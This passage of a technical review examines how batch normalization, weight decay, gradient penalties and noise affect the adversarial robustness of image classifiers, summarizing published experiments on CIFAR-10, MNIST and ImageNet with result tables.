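| With BN, limited | 99.4% | 47.9% | 95.3% | 24.5% |
| Without BN, limited | 99.3% | 78.5% | 92.1% | 41.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the limits raised robust accuracy by only 2 points with BN, and removing BN raised it by another 17. On MNIST, the limits helped a lot even with BN. These results are the best evidence from trained networks that BN weakens control over amplification. They do not show how the effect changes with depth, because ResNet-18 was the only architecture that could train both with and without BN.

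Limiting the BN layers separately worked badly. When each BN layer's norm was capped at 1 alongside four older methods for limiting convolutions, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 27% and 86%, and accuracy under PGD was between 13% and 18%. A separate cap is stricter than necessary, since a BN layer with a large norm is harmless if the convolution before it shrinks its input enough. Limiting each convolution and its BN layer as a pair avoided most of this loss of accuracy. The norms of the pairs approached 1 even where the BN layer's own norm was up to ten times larger, and the network became more robust than when the limits ignored BN.

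## Batch normalization in adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive without constraining each layer separately. The network trains on attacked images, so relying on a feature that an allowed perturbation can reverse increases its loss. Adversarial training can therefore test the idea that batch normalization (BN) leads networks to rely on non-robust features. If BN only makes such features easier to use, penalizing them should close the robustness gap between networks with and without BN.

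In the two-coordinate example, a learner that minimizes error on perturbed points would avoid relying on the fragile coordinate. Rescaling would not prevent this, because the learner could give that coordinate a small weight.

The test cannot single out the feature account, because adversarial training should also suppress tilted boundaries and adversarial bugs, which raise the loss on attacked images too. It can, however, show whether BN forces a network to be fragile or only makes fragile solutions easier to reach.

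### Training on attacked images only

Benz and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with and without BN, using only attacked images. BN changed neither robust accuracy nor LIGS, the similarity of the loss gradient at nearby images. They argue that this is because adversarial training discards non-robust features. Networks with instance, layer and group normalization showed similar trends.

Their listed settings for adversarial training limit perturbations to a fairly small $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by about 2.3 on the 0 to 255 scale. Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner (2021) used larger perturbations in *Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization* and found that BN helped. They trained a convolutional network on images perturbed under an $\ell_\infty$ limit slightly above the one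 used in testing.

| Data and test limit | Clean, without BN | Clean, with BN | AutoAttack, without BN | AutoAttack, with BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | did not train | 99.5% | did not train | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65.1% | 75.5% | 34.5% | 39.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 10/255 | 55.8% | 69.1% | 28.5% | 33.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.9% | 54.2% | 16.9% | 22.5% |

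In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, batch normalization raised robust accuracy by about 5 points, whereas it usually lowers robust accuracy in standard training. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy by 3 points under AutoAttack and by 11 points on clean images.

Sridhar and colleagues attribute the gain to easier optimization. Without BN, the training gradients were large, the loss curved sharply as the weights changed, and some networks predicted the same class for every image. BN reduced both the gradients and the curvature. The low clean accuracy of the networks without BN also suggests that they had not learned the task well. Better initial weights or a more carefully chosen learning rate might therefore produce some of the same gain without BN.

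BN also helped in interval bound propagation, a training method that computes bounds on every activation over all allowed perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, BN raised the share of test images guaranteed to be classified correctly from 25.3% to 27.1%. This result does not depend on how well an attack searches, so gradient masking cannot explain it.

Very deep networks with BN can also become robust. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille trained ResNets with BN on adversarially perturbed ImageNet images. Accuracy under attack rose from 42.2% with 152 layers to 46.7% with 638. The deepest network should have been the easiest to attack if BN's amplification compounded from layer to layer in trained networks and training could not counteract it.

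### Mixing clean and attacked images

Many forms of adversarial training include clean images as well, to preserve clean accuracy. The usual loss is

$$\tfrac12 L(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12 L(\theta,x+\delta,y),$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation found by the attack. Non-robust features still lower the first term, so this objective penalizes them less consistently than training on attacked images alone.

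Xie and Yuille compared the two approaches using ResNet-152 on ImageNet. Their attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale and were designed to make the network predict one randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing just any error. They trained the networks against 30 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) and tested them against up to 2,000.

| Training images and normalization | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps |
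|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked only, BN | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Clean and attacked, BN | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| Clean and attacked, separate BN layers (set for attacked images) | 64.4% | 51.8% | 38.3% |
| Clean and attacked, group normalization | 67.5% | 52.1% | 39.0% |

With a single set of BN layers, mixed training gave higher accuracy than training on attacked images alone under the 10-step attack, but much lower accuracy under the 2,000-step attack. The contrast was greater when training used only 5 attack steps. The mixed network's accuracy then fell from 41.5% at 10 test steps to zero at 2,000, while that of the network trained on attacked images alone fell from 54.0% to 35.9%. This pattern suggests gradient masking.

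Removing 40% of the clean images lowered accuracy under the 2,000-step attack from 20.9% to 15.3%, but removing 60% raised it to 29.1% and removing all of them raised it to 39.2%. Including even one clean image for every five attacked ones reduced accuracy from 39.2% to 32.1%.

Group normalization avoided the loss of robustness without removing any clean images. The mixed objective therefore does not explain the loss by itself.

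### The two-distribution hypothesis

Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and attacked images come from two different distributions, and that BN fails because it estimates one mean and variance for the mixture. Suppose a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 1 and variance 4 on attacked ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 2.75. After normalization, the clean values have mean −0.30 and standard deviation 0.60, and the attacked values have mean 0.30 and standard deviation 1.21. If BN normalized the two groups separately, each would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

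To remedy this, they gave the network two sets of BN layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shared all the other weights. With the set for attacked images, the network was almost as robust as one trained only on attacked images. With the set for clean images, it reached 79.3% clean accuracy, slightly above the 78.9% of standard training. But in practice images aren't labelled as clean or attacked, so users have to choose one set for all images or combine the two.

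In a sample of 20 channels, the two sets had clearly different running statistics, with larger means and variances for attacked images. Xie and Yuille took this as support for their hypothesis. However, each set also has its own learned scales and shifts, which change the inputs to every later layer, so the statistics in later layers could differ partly because the scales and shifts do.

*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) separated these two parts of the design. Separate scales and shifts matched the full design's performance without separate statistics. The scales and shifts also determined how robust the network was at test time. The paper therefore replaces the two-distribution hypothesis with a two-task hypothesis, in which clean and attacked images pose different tasks for the network.

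The two-task hypothesis fits the feature account well. Fragile features help with clean images but hurt with attacked ones, and separate scales let the network strengthen a channel for one task and weaken it for the other. The group normalization result is harder to explain, because that network was robust with only one set of scales and shifts. But its clean accuracy was 67.5%, about 12 points below that of the network with two sets, so it had not learned to do both tasks equally well.

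Outdated statistics still have some effect in adversarial training. Xie and Yuille found that batch variances had not settled to their running values by the end of training. They switched to the running statistics for the last 10 epochs, so that the layer behaved the same way in training and testing. For a model trained only on attacked images, this raised accuracy under attack from 39.2% to 42.2%.

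### When mixed training works with BN

Mixing clean and attacked images in training does not always make a network with BN fragile. Xie and Yuille report that the mixture worked on ImageNet when they halved the perturbation limit to 8, and that it had worked in earlier studies on smaller data sets. They suggest that the distributions of clean and attacked images are closer together in these cases.

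Sridhar and colleagues nevertheless found that, on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, BN lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 16.5% to 12.5% when training gave equal weight to clean and attacked images. Under TRADES, which combines a loss on clean images with a penalty for changing the prediction under attack, BN made almost no difference to robustness.

In the equally weighted experiment, BN also lowered clean accuracy from 81.1% to 51.3%, whereas the mixed network with BN kept 78.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet. Different batching may explain this gap. Xie and Yuille put clean and attacked images in the same mini-batch, so their running statistics described the mixture used in training. If clean and attacked images are instead processed in separate batches, each batch uses its own statistics in training, but the running statistics used at test time average the two and match neither.

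Sridhar and colleagues proposed normalizing both groups with the statistics of just one, which would remove this mismatch. Some of the reported damage from mixed training may therefore come from how the software handles batches, rather than from an inability of BN networks to learn both tasks.

### Using attacked images to raise clean accuracy

Separate BN layers can also turn adversarial training into a way of improving ordinary accuracy. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, called their version AdvProp. Each training step works as follows:

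1. Attack a clean mini-batch, using the auxiliary BN layers to compute the gradients.
2. Pass the clean images through the main BN layers and the attacked images through the auxiliary ones.
3. Add the two losses and update the shared weights.

After training, they discard the auxiliary layers and use the main ones to classify every image. The auxiliary layers add only 0.5% to the parameters of EfficientNet-B7, the larger of the two convolutional networks compared next.

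Training only on attacked images reduced the clean ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B3 from 81.7% to 78.2%. Fine-tuning on clean images afterwards recovered most of the loss, and in EfficientNet-B7 it raised accuracy to 84.8%, slightly above standard training. AdvProp did better still, and the table compares it with standard training for EfficientNet-B7.

| Test | Standard training | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
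| ImageNet, accuracy | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| Corrupted ImageNet, mean corruption error | 59.4% | 52.9% |
| ImageNet-A, difficult natural photographs, accuracy | 37.7% | 44.7% |
| Stylized ImageNet, altered textures, accuracy | 21.8% | 26.6% |

A larger network, EfficientNet-B8, reached 85.5% on ImageNet. Clean accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and by at least 0.6 points for larger ones. Xie and colleagues tried attack limits from 1 to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale and reported the best result for each network, which makes the smallest gains less certain. This selection probably explains only a small part of the improvements on altered images.

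With a five-step attack, AdvProp needs about seven forward and backward passes per mini-batch instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reduces the computation needed to generate attacked images and aims to keep most of the benefit.

These gains do not make the final classifier adversarially robust, since it uses the BN layers for clean images. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, a ResNet-26 with separate BN layers for clean and attacked images reached 69.7% clean accuracy on ImageNet when it used the layers for clean images. With the same layers, its accuracy fell to zero under APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, even though its shared filters had learned from attacked images throughout training.

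### Removing normalization layers

Haotao Wang and colleagues, who wrote that paper, avoided the choice between two sets by removing BN. Their method, NoFrost, trains a normalizer-free ResNet on equal shares of clean and attacked images. This architecture standardizes the weights of each layer instead of normalizing activations, so it needs no statistics from the images. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

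| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN, standard | 76.06% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| BN, clean and attacked images | 59.28% | 13.57% | 6.23% |
| BN, TRADES | 49.25% | 14.80% | 6.66% |
| NoFrost, clean and attacked images | 74.06% | 22.45% | 9.36% |

NoFrost lost only 2.00 points of clean accuracy compared with standard training of a ResNet-50 with BN. The paper's abstract lists NoFrost's accuracy under PGD as 23.56%, but the detailed results list 22.45%. The choice of attack makes a larger difference than this discrepancy. Compared with mixed training with BN, NoFrost gained 8.9 points under PGD but only 3.1 under AutoAttack, the stronger attack.

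The normalizer-free architecture is not robust after standard training, so the gain comes from combining it with adversarial training. But the new network also standardizes its weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing BN.

A test with ResNet-26 indicates roughly how much the other changes contribute. Replacing BN with instance normalization raised clean accuracy from 52.7% to 56.8% and accuracy under PGD from 10.6% to 11.1%, while NoFrost reached 70.1% and 12.2%. Removing the dependence on batch statistics thus produced about a quarter of NoFrost's gain in clean accuracy and a third of its small gain in robustness. These shares are rough, because instance normalization can itself reduce accuracy.

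NoFrost also did much better than separate BN layers, which were designed for mixed training. Wang and colleagues averaged the class scores from the two sets of layers in different proportions to vary the trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy. When both ResNet-26 networks had about 6.3% accuracy under APGD-CE, NoFrost had 70.1% clean accuracy and the network with separate BN layers had 57.1%. Mixed statistics alone cannot explain this 13-point advantage, unless averaging the scores combines the two sets poorly.

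The comparison lacks one important baseline, a BN network trained only on attacked images at the same limit of 8/255. Xie and Yuille had found that, at their larger limit, removing clean images from training nearly doubled the robustness of a network with BN. Without that baseline, NoFrost shows that a network without BN can handle mixed training well, but it does not show that BN limits the robustness adversarial training can achieve.

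With perturbation limits of 2, 4 and 8, NoFrost's clean accuracy was 69.9%, 66.1% and 74.1%. The rise at a limit of 8 is unexpected, because adversarial training with larger perturbations usually reduces clean accuracy more. The network may have learned less from the attacked images at that limit and stayed closer to a standard classifier. A difference in training settings could also explain the rise.

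With a perturbation limit of 4, NoFrost kept 36.1% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Two less compute-intensive forms of adversarial training kept 31.7% and 31.9%. This further suggests that NoFrost works well, but those methods also generate attacks differently.

Wang and colleagues also measured the thickness of the networks' decision boundaries. At a thick boundary, the network's output shifts gradually from one class to another. In ResNet-26, the boundary region along the direction of an attack was 31.5 units thick with NoFrost, 17.5 with BN and 13.8 with separate BN layers. These measurements fit the idea that removing BN leaves more room between classes, but they come from only 500 images in ten classes, and the networks differ greatly in clean accuracy.

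These experiments do not show that any one normalization layer is best for adversarial training. Networks with BN did better than networks without normalization when trained only on attacked images, but group normalization and normalizer-free networks did better than BN when training mixed clean and attacked images. The comparisons date from 2019 to 2022 and cover plain convolutional networks and ResNets. Architectures such as ConvNeXt, which use layer normalization, also differ from these networks in many other ways, so their robustness would not by itself show that layer normalization is the better choice.

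### Training only the BN layers

The results with separate BN layers suggest that a small share of a network's parameters can greatly change how robust it is. The CIFAR-10 experiment by Walter and colleagues also suggests this, since retraining only the BN layers of a standard network on attacked images made it moderately robust.

Training the first convolution and the final classification layer as well as the BN layers raised the standard network's accuracy under AutoAttack only from 29.5% to 31.8%, and its clean accuracy from 70.3% to 73.1%. With random frozen weights, the features were good enough for ordinary classification, reaching 64.8% clean accuracy, but robust accuracy stayed at about 2%.

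The moderate success on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to every classifier. Xie and Yuille retrained the BN layers of a standard ResNet-152 on attacked ImageNet images, and its accuracy under 2,000-step PGD was 0%. The perturbation limit was twice as large as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and the task had 1,000 classes instead of ten. Robust features from standard training may be too few or too weak for this harder setting.

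The reverse experiment worked much better. When a network trained only on attacked images had its BN layers retrained on clean images for a few epochs, its clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%. BN layers can select and reweight existing features but cannot supply missing ones. The filters learned from attacked images therefore contained much of what a standard classifier needs, while those from standard training lacked what a robust classifier needs.

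Zeise and Vlaar study the role of BN layers in adversarial training. They use partial adversarial training and pretraining, and vary the optimization strategy for the BN layers to see how it affects robustness and interacts with other model design choices. BN layers typically hold less than 0.2% of a model's trainable parameters, but Zeise and Vlaar call their effect on robustness "outsized" in the paper's title.

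A large effect from so few parameters may not be unique to BN. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, Gopal and colleagues (2025) identify the layers that rely most on non-robust features, regardless of layer type, fine-tune only those layers on attacked images, and update the selection as training proceeds. This improved both clean and robust accuracy by more than 2% over existing adversarial training methods. Comparing BN layers with an equally small set of other parameters would show whether the normalization matters or whether adjusting any well-placed set of weights has a similar effect.

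## Weight decay and other regularizers compared with batch normalization

Practitioners usually choose between regularizers by comparing clean accuracy. Ioffe and Szegedy used this measure when they suggested that batch normalization (BN) could replace part of a network's weight decay. Galloway and colleagues tested the same substitution under adversarial attack. Their experiments began as a reply to the claim that classifiers become more vulnerable as images get larger.

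### Vulnerability and image size

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that the effect of an attack grows in proportion to the number of input values, $d$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected this to the square root of $d$. To a first approximation, an attack that may change each pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by

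$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

Larger images add terms to this sum, but each term gets smaller. Before training, a unit's random weights usually have a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps activations about the same size from layer to layer. For a single linear unit, a typical weight is then about $1/\sqrt d$, and the sum is about $d/\sqrt d=\sqrt d$. Enlarging a colour image from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels multiplies $d$ by 64 and the effect of the attack by 8.

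The same result holds for deep networks before training. The gradient of a class score $f$ with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output. With two hidden layers of $n_1$ and $n_2$ units, there are $n_1n_2$ paths. The usual initial weights have a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs, and ReLU blocks half of the paths at each layer, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]\approx n_1n_2\cdot\frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{n_1}\cdot\frac{1}{n_2}=\frac{1}{d} .$$

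Because the layer widths cancel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that vulnerability hardly depends on the architecture. Their proof covers fully connected and convolutional layers but not skip connections. It assumes that the weights are independent, so it does not apply after training.

To test trained networks, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a similar convolutional network at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the sum of the gradient's absolute values still grew with $\sqrt d$, and so did vulnerability. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, about a fifth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it, but by then clean accuracy had begun to fall.

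Galloway and colleagues argued that BN had confounded this result by making the assumptions about initial weights hold after training too. A network without BN can reduce its gradients by shrinking its weights, but shrinking the weights of a normalized layer has no such effect because BN cancels their scale. Galloway and colleagues therefore removed BN, added weight decay and checked whether vulnerability still grew with image size.

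### How the weight norm changes the loss

Their case for weight decay starts from a linear classifier with weights $w$, bias $b$ and labels $y=\pm1$. Its score is the norm of the weights times the signed distance $D(x)$ from the image to the decision boundary:

$$w\cdot x+b=\lVert w\rVert\,D(x).$$

The logistic loss is $\zeta(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the score times the label. Training therefore minimizes the average of

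$$\zeta\big(\lVert w\rVert\,y\,D(x)\big).$$

The distance depends only on where the boundary lies, and the norm determines how steeply the loss changes with distance. The table gives the loss for three images, one of which is on the wrong side of the boundary.

| Weight norm | Misclassified, distance 0.1 | Correct, distance 0.1 | Correct, distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.744 | 0.644 | 0.313 |
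| 10 | 1.313 | 0.313 | 0.00005 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.00005 | 0.00000 |

With a weight norm of 100, moving the boundary from 0.1 to 1 away from a correctly classified image lowers the loss by only 0.00005, which is too little to have much effect on training. With a norm of 1, the same move lowers the loss by 0.33. Weight decay keeps the norm small, so training continues to push the boundary away from images that the model already classifies correctly. In Tanay and Griffin's account, weight decay reduces the deviation angle in the same way.

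Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by 10 greatly changes the loss but leaves every prediction unchanged, with or without an attack. Accuracy under attack improves only if the decision boundary moves, so a smaller loss under attack is weak evidence of robustness by itself.

### A linear classifier on enlarged digits

Galloway and colleagues first trained a single linear layer on MNIST digits of 28, 56, 84 and 112 pixels per side, enlarging the images by copying pixels. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at a limit of 0.1, a tenth of the standard deviation of the pixel values. At width 28 without weight decay, accuracy was 92.4% on clean images and 53.9% under attack. The table gives the results for the larger images as fractions of the values at width 28.

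| Width | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | none | 1.00 | 0.33 | 2.45 |
| 56 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 84 | none | 1.00 | 0.10 | 4.15 |
| 84 | 0.0225 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| 112 | none | 0.99 | 0.10 | 5.96 |
| 112 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

At width 112, the classifier trained without weight decay kept about 5% accuracy under attack, while the one trained with it kept about 54%. Their clean accuracies differed by about half a point. The 5% figure is uncertain because the paper gives its margin of error as 0.09 in the text and 0.2 in a table, but the same pattern appears at the other widths.

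Without weight decay, vulnerability grew even faster than the theorem predicts. When the square root of the number of pixels was 2, 3 and 4 times its value at width 28, the increase in loss caused by an attack with a limit of 0.05 was 2.4, 4.1 and 6.3 times its value at that width. This model had no BN, so BN is not necessary for vulnerability to grow with image size.

Copying pixels adds no information, which makes it possible to work out what went wrong. Suppose the enlarged image contains $c$ copies of each original pixel, and let $v$ be the sum of the weights on one pixel's copies. With a learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, a training step changes $v$ to

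$$v-\eta c\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}+\frac{\lambda}{c}\,v\right).$$

This is the same as training on the original images with a learning rate $c$ times higher and weight decay $c$ times weaker. At width 112, $c$ is 16, so the same number of epochs trains the classifier much further. Galloway and colleagues' weight decay settings were almost proportional to $c$, because dividing them by $c$ gives 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.0031. Their regularized classifiers were therefore trained on nearly the same problem at every width.

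The random initial weights add to the vulnerability. In a clean image, all copies of a pixel are identical, so differences between their weights have no effect on the output, and training without weight decay never changes these differences. An attacker can exploit them by altering each copy separately. Weight decay shrinks the differences at every step. At width 56, with a learning rate of 0.01 and 50 epochs on all 60,000 training images, they would shrink to about a tenth of their initial size.

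The growth with image size in this experiment thus comes from how the classifier was trained, as Galloway and colleagues concluded. This result fits Tanay and Griffin's finding that linear classifiers trained on small images of digits and on enlarged ones could withstand about the same change per pixel. The calculation holds only roughly for real photographs, which gain detail at higher resolution, so their neighbouring pixels are similar but not identical.

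### One BN layer in a small network

Galloway and colleagues then trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers, with and without one BN layer. They reused the weight decay settings chosen for the linear classifier and did not tune them further. The attack was an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, with 100 steps and the same limit of 0.1. Before enlarging the images, they also added Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the pixel values. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

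| Width | Weight decay | BN | Clean | Noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | none | no | 97.95% | 93.0% | 66.7% |
| 28 | none | yes | 97.88% | 76.6% | 22.9% |
| 56 | none | no | 98.19% | 93.8% | 53.2% |
| 56 | none | yes | 98.22% | 79.3% | 8.6% |
| 56 | 0.01 | no | 97.62% | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| 56 | 0.01 | yes | 96.23% | 90.2% | 66.2% |
| 84 | none | no | 98.27% | 94.3% | 47.6% |
| 84 | none | yes | 98.28% | 80.5% | 6.1% |
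| 84 | 0.0225 | no | 96.99% | 95.7% | 87.9% |
| 84 | 0.0225 | yes | 93.30% | 87.7% | 65.1% |

At width 28, the BN layer changed clean accuracy by less than a tenth of a point and lowered accuracy under attack by 44 points. Clean accuracy alone would give no reason to prefer either network.

At width 56, choosing among the four networks by clean accuracy would be a mistake for anyone concerned about attacks. The network with BN and no weight decay had the highest clean accuracy, 0.6 points above the network with weight decay and no BN, but its accuracy was 79 points lower under attack and 17 points lower under noise. As Galloway and colleagues acknowledge, this comparison takes the 2015 advice to an extreme, since Ioffe and Szegedy had only reduced weight decay rather than removing it.

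The results support only part of the claim that BN confounded the earlier work. Without BN or weight decay, the attack raised the loss by 0.99 at width 28 and by 2.22 at width 84, which is 2.2 times as much. With BN, it raised the loss by 3.30 at width 28 and by 7.72 at width 84, which is 2.3 times as much. BN therefore more than tripled the damage from the attack at every width but hardly changed how quickly the damage grew with image size. A deep network with BN in every layer might behave differently.

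Weight decay removed the dependence on image size. With it, accuracy under attack was almost the same at widths 56 and 84, both without BN (87.9% at each) and with BN (66.2% and 65.1%). However, at width 84 it lowered clean accuracy by 5.0 points in the network with BN, compared with 1.3 points in the network without BN. These penalties were strong and suited to a linear classifier, so a setting tuned for the network with BN might have reduced its clean accuracy less.

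Galloway and colleagues also tested their models on images in which an attacker had changed the digit enough to change the correct answer, while trying to keep a classifier's prediction the same. A classifier that is robust to small perturbations can be more likely to misclassify such images, because it may have learned to ignore changes that matter. Their models with weight decay classified 86 of 100 images correctly, compared with 74 for models with BN. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the results show no sign that weight decay improved robustness by making the classifier ignore meaningful changes.

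All of this evidence comes from experiments on handwritten digits with very small networks. Galloway and colleagues suspected that stronger weight decay in the networks without BN would widen the robustness gap on ImageNet too, but they did not test this because it required too much computation.

### Weight decay before a BN layer

Weight decay should do less for weights that feed into a BN layer, because shrinking them cannot make the loss less steep in the way that it does for a linear classifier. Shrinking these weights does change how fast they learn, however. When the weights are half as large, their gradient is twice as large, and each training step changes them four times as much relative to their size. In general, the effective learning rate is proportional to

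$$\frac{\eta}{\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the nominal learning rate. Weight decay on these weights therefore acts partly as a way of keeping the learning rate high. Galloway and colleagues cite earlier work by van Laarhoven and others on this effect, and regard it as complementary to their own explanation.

Yet weight decay raised accuracy under attack from 8.6% to 66.2% in the width-56 network with BN. One reason is that classifiers rarely have BN after their last layer, so penalizing that layer's weights still limits the size of the scores. Galloway and colleagues expected this effect to persist, though to a lesser degree. Their network also had only one BN layer, so the scale of other weights still mattered.

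Weight decay can also change the direction of weights before a BN layer, a change that BN does not cancel. The penalty shrinks every weight by the same factor, while the gradient restores only the parts that affect the training loss. On enlarged digits, the random differences between the weights for copies of the same pixel therefore shrink relative to the learned pattern. This could explain why weight decay made the network with BN almost equally robust at both widths.

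If weight decay does not apply to BN's learned scales, the network can enlarge those scales to make up for smaller weights in the next layer, and the scores can grow as before. Experiments that combine BN with weight decay are therefore hard to interpret unless they report whether the decay applies to the scales.

### Other training choices and LIGS

Benz and colleagues seem to contradict the finding that weight decay matters. They varied the weight decay, initial learning rate, optimizer, width, depth and activation function of their networks and measured local input gradient similarity (LIGS). They found that most of these choices had little effect on LIGS and concluded that only normalization had a significant and consistent influence.

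Wider networks had slightly higher LIGS and deeper ones slightly lower. Replacing ReLU with a leaky version, which lets a small fraction of each negative value through, made no visible difference. Adam gave slightly higher LIGS than ordinary gradient descent. Strong weight decay raised LIGS early in training but left it slightly lower at the end, and a high initial learning rate of 0.5 had a similar effect. In both cases, clean accuracy started lower and ended higher.

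Benz and colleagues do not state whether these networks contained BN, but their usual test network was a ResNet18, which normally contains it. If these networks did too, weight decay would have acted on most of their layers mainly through the effective learning rate, which would explain why weight decay and the learning rate had such similar effects on LIGS. The results would then describe weight decay in networks with BN and not how it compares with BN.

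The penalty strength may also differ. Benz and colleagues used 0.0005 as their standard setting, while Galloway and colleagues used 0.01 to 0.05.

Even without these differences, the two findings would be compatible, because LIGS does not depend on the size of the gradients. It equals 1 for any two-class linear classifier, however robust. A regularizer can therefore greatly change accuracy under attack without changing LIGS.

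A fair test would use an architecture that trains well both with and without BN, such as VGG11, and train each version with a range of weight decay settings up to at least 0.01. It would keep the data, the number of training steps and the treatment of BN's scales fixed, and tune the learning rate separately for each version. For the layers before BN, it would also need a control that adjusts the learning rate to keep $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$ constant, because an apparent effect of weight decay could otherwise be due to faster learning. Measuring LIGS and robust accuracy on the same networks, and comparing networks with similar clean accuracy, would show whether the two regularizers work differently.

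### Gradient penalties and early stopping

A penalty on the input gradient avoids the problem that BN creates for weight decay. Rescaling the weights before a BN layer cannot reduce this gradient, so the penalty falls only if the network becomes less sensitive to its input.

Adversarial training is closely related to such a penalty. For a small perturbation $\delta$ of size $\varepsilon$, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that training equally on clean and attacked images minimizes approximately

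$$L(x,y)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x,y)\rVert_* ,$$

where the norm marked with a star depends on the attack. An $\ell_2$ attack gives the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack gives the sum of its absolute values. The $\ell_2$ version is close to a method that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new images.

On CIFAR-10, gradient penalties gave nearly the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability as training on images from one-step attacks or from projected gradient descent (PGD). The networks had six convolutional layers, each with batch normalization, and vulnerability was measured under PGD with a limit of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 on the 0 to 255 scale. A regularizer can therefore work well in a network with batch normalization if it penalizes sensitivity directly. The perturbation limit was small, however,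 and the first-order approximation behind gradient penalties becomes less reliable for larger perturbations.

The length of training also affects robustness. In the experiments with enlarged CIFAR-10 images, test accuracy kept improving after the training loss had reached its minimum, but robustness fell sharply. The gradients became smaller on the training images and larger on the test images, and this gap was wider for larger images. Stopping early therefore acted as a defence, but it left clean accuracy a few points lower.

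Haldar and colleagues' networks without BN instead became more robust with longer training. BN might explain the difference, but the two groups also used different data and training methods.

The choice of pooling layer, which shrinks the grid of activations, can also affect robustness with little change in clean accuracy. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks with BN for each of three ways of shrinking the grid: averaging neighbouring values, keeping the largest, or skipping positions. Clean accuracy was very similar across all the networks, but those that averaged were more robust. Averaging uses fixed weights of $1/n$ for $n$ values, which are smaller than the usual random weights of about $1/\sqrt n$ and so reduce the gradient. The benefit after training was smaller than the theory predicts.

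### Noise as a regularizer

Adding random noise to training images is another way to make a network less sensitive, and it takes less computation. But the effects of noise in different pixels mostly cancel. If a linear classifier's weights are all of equal size, noise on a CIFAR-10 image has to be about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55, times as large as an attack to change the score by the same amount. Training with mild noise therefore does not prepare a classifier for an attack of the same size per pixel.

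A regularizer's effect on accuracy for corrupted images depends on the type of corruption. Benz and colleagues cite work by Ford and colleagues in which training with Gaussian noise, like adversarial training, made classifiers much more accurate on noisy images but less accurate on images with fog or reduced contrast. Averaging over all corruption types can hide this tradeoff, just as it hid much of the accuracy loss that BN causes on noisy images. A regularizer's average result therefore depends on how many types of noise the benchmark includes.

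A newer method puts the noise inside the normalization layer. Eftekhari and Papyan (2025), in *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, propose normality normalization, which extends BN or another normalization layer by making each channel's values follow a normal distribution more closely. They reason that, for a given mean and variance, a normally distributed signal keeps the most information when Gaussian noise is added to it. After the usual normalization, the layer transforms each value $h\ge0$ into

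$$\frac{(1+h)^{\tau}-1}{\tau},$$

with a matching formula for negative values. The layer estimates $\tau$ from each mini-batch, and a value of 1 leaves the activations unchanged. With $\tau=0.5$, an activation of 3 becomes 2 and an activation of 1 becomes 0.83, so a long tail of large values gets shorter. During training, the layer then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the channel's average deviation from its mean.

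This improved clean accuracy. In ResNet18s trained without data augmentation, accuracy rose from 88.9% with BN to 90.4% with normality normalization on CIFAR-10, and from 62.0% to 65.8% on CIFAR-100. Both the transformation and the noise contributed to the gains. In a separate ResNet34 test, the scaled noise gave higher clean accuracy than a Gaussian form of dropout, but that test did not measure robustness.

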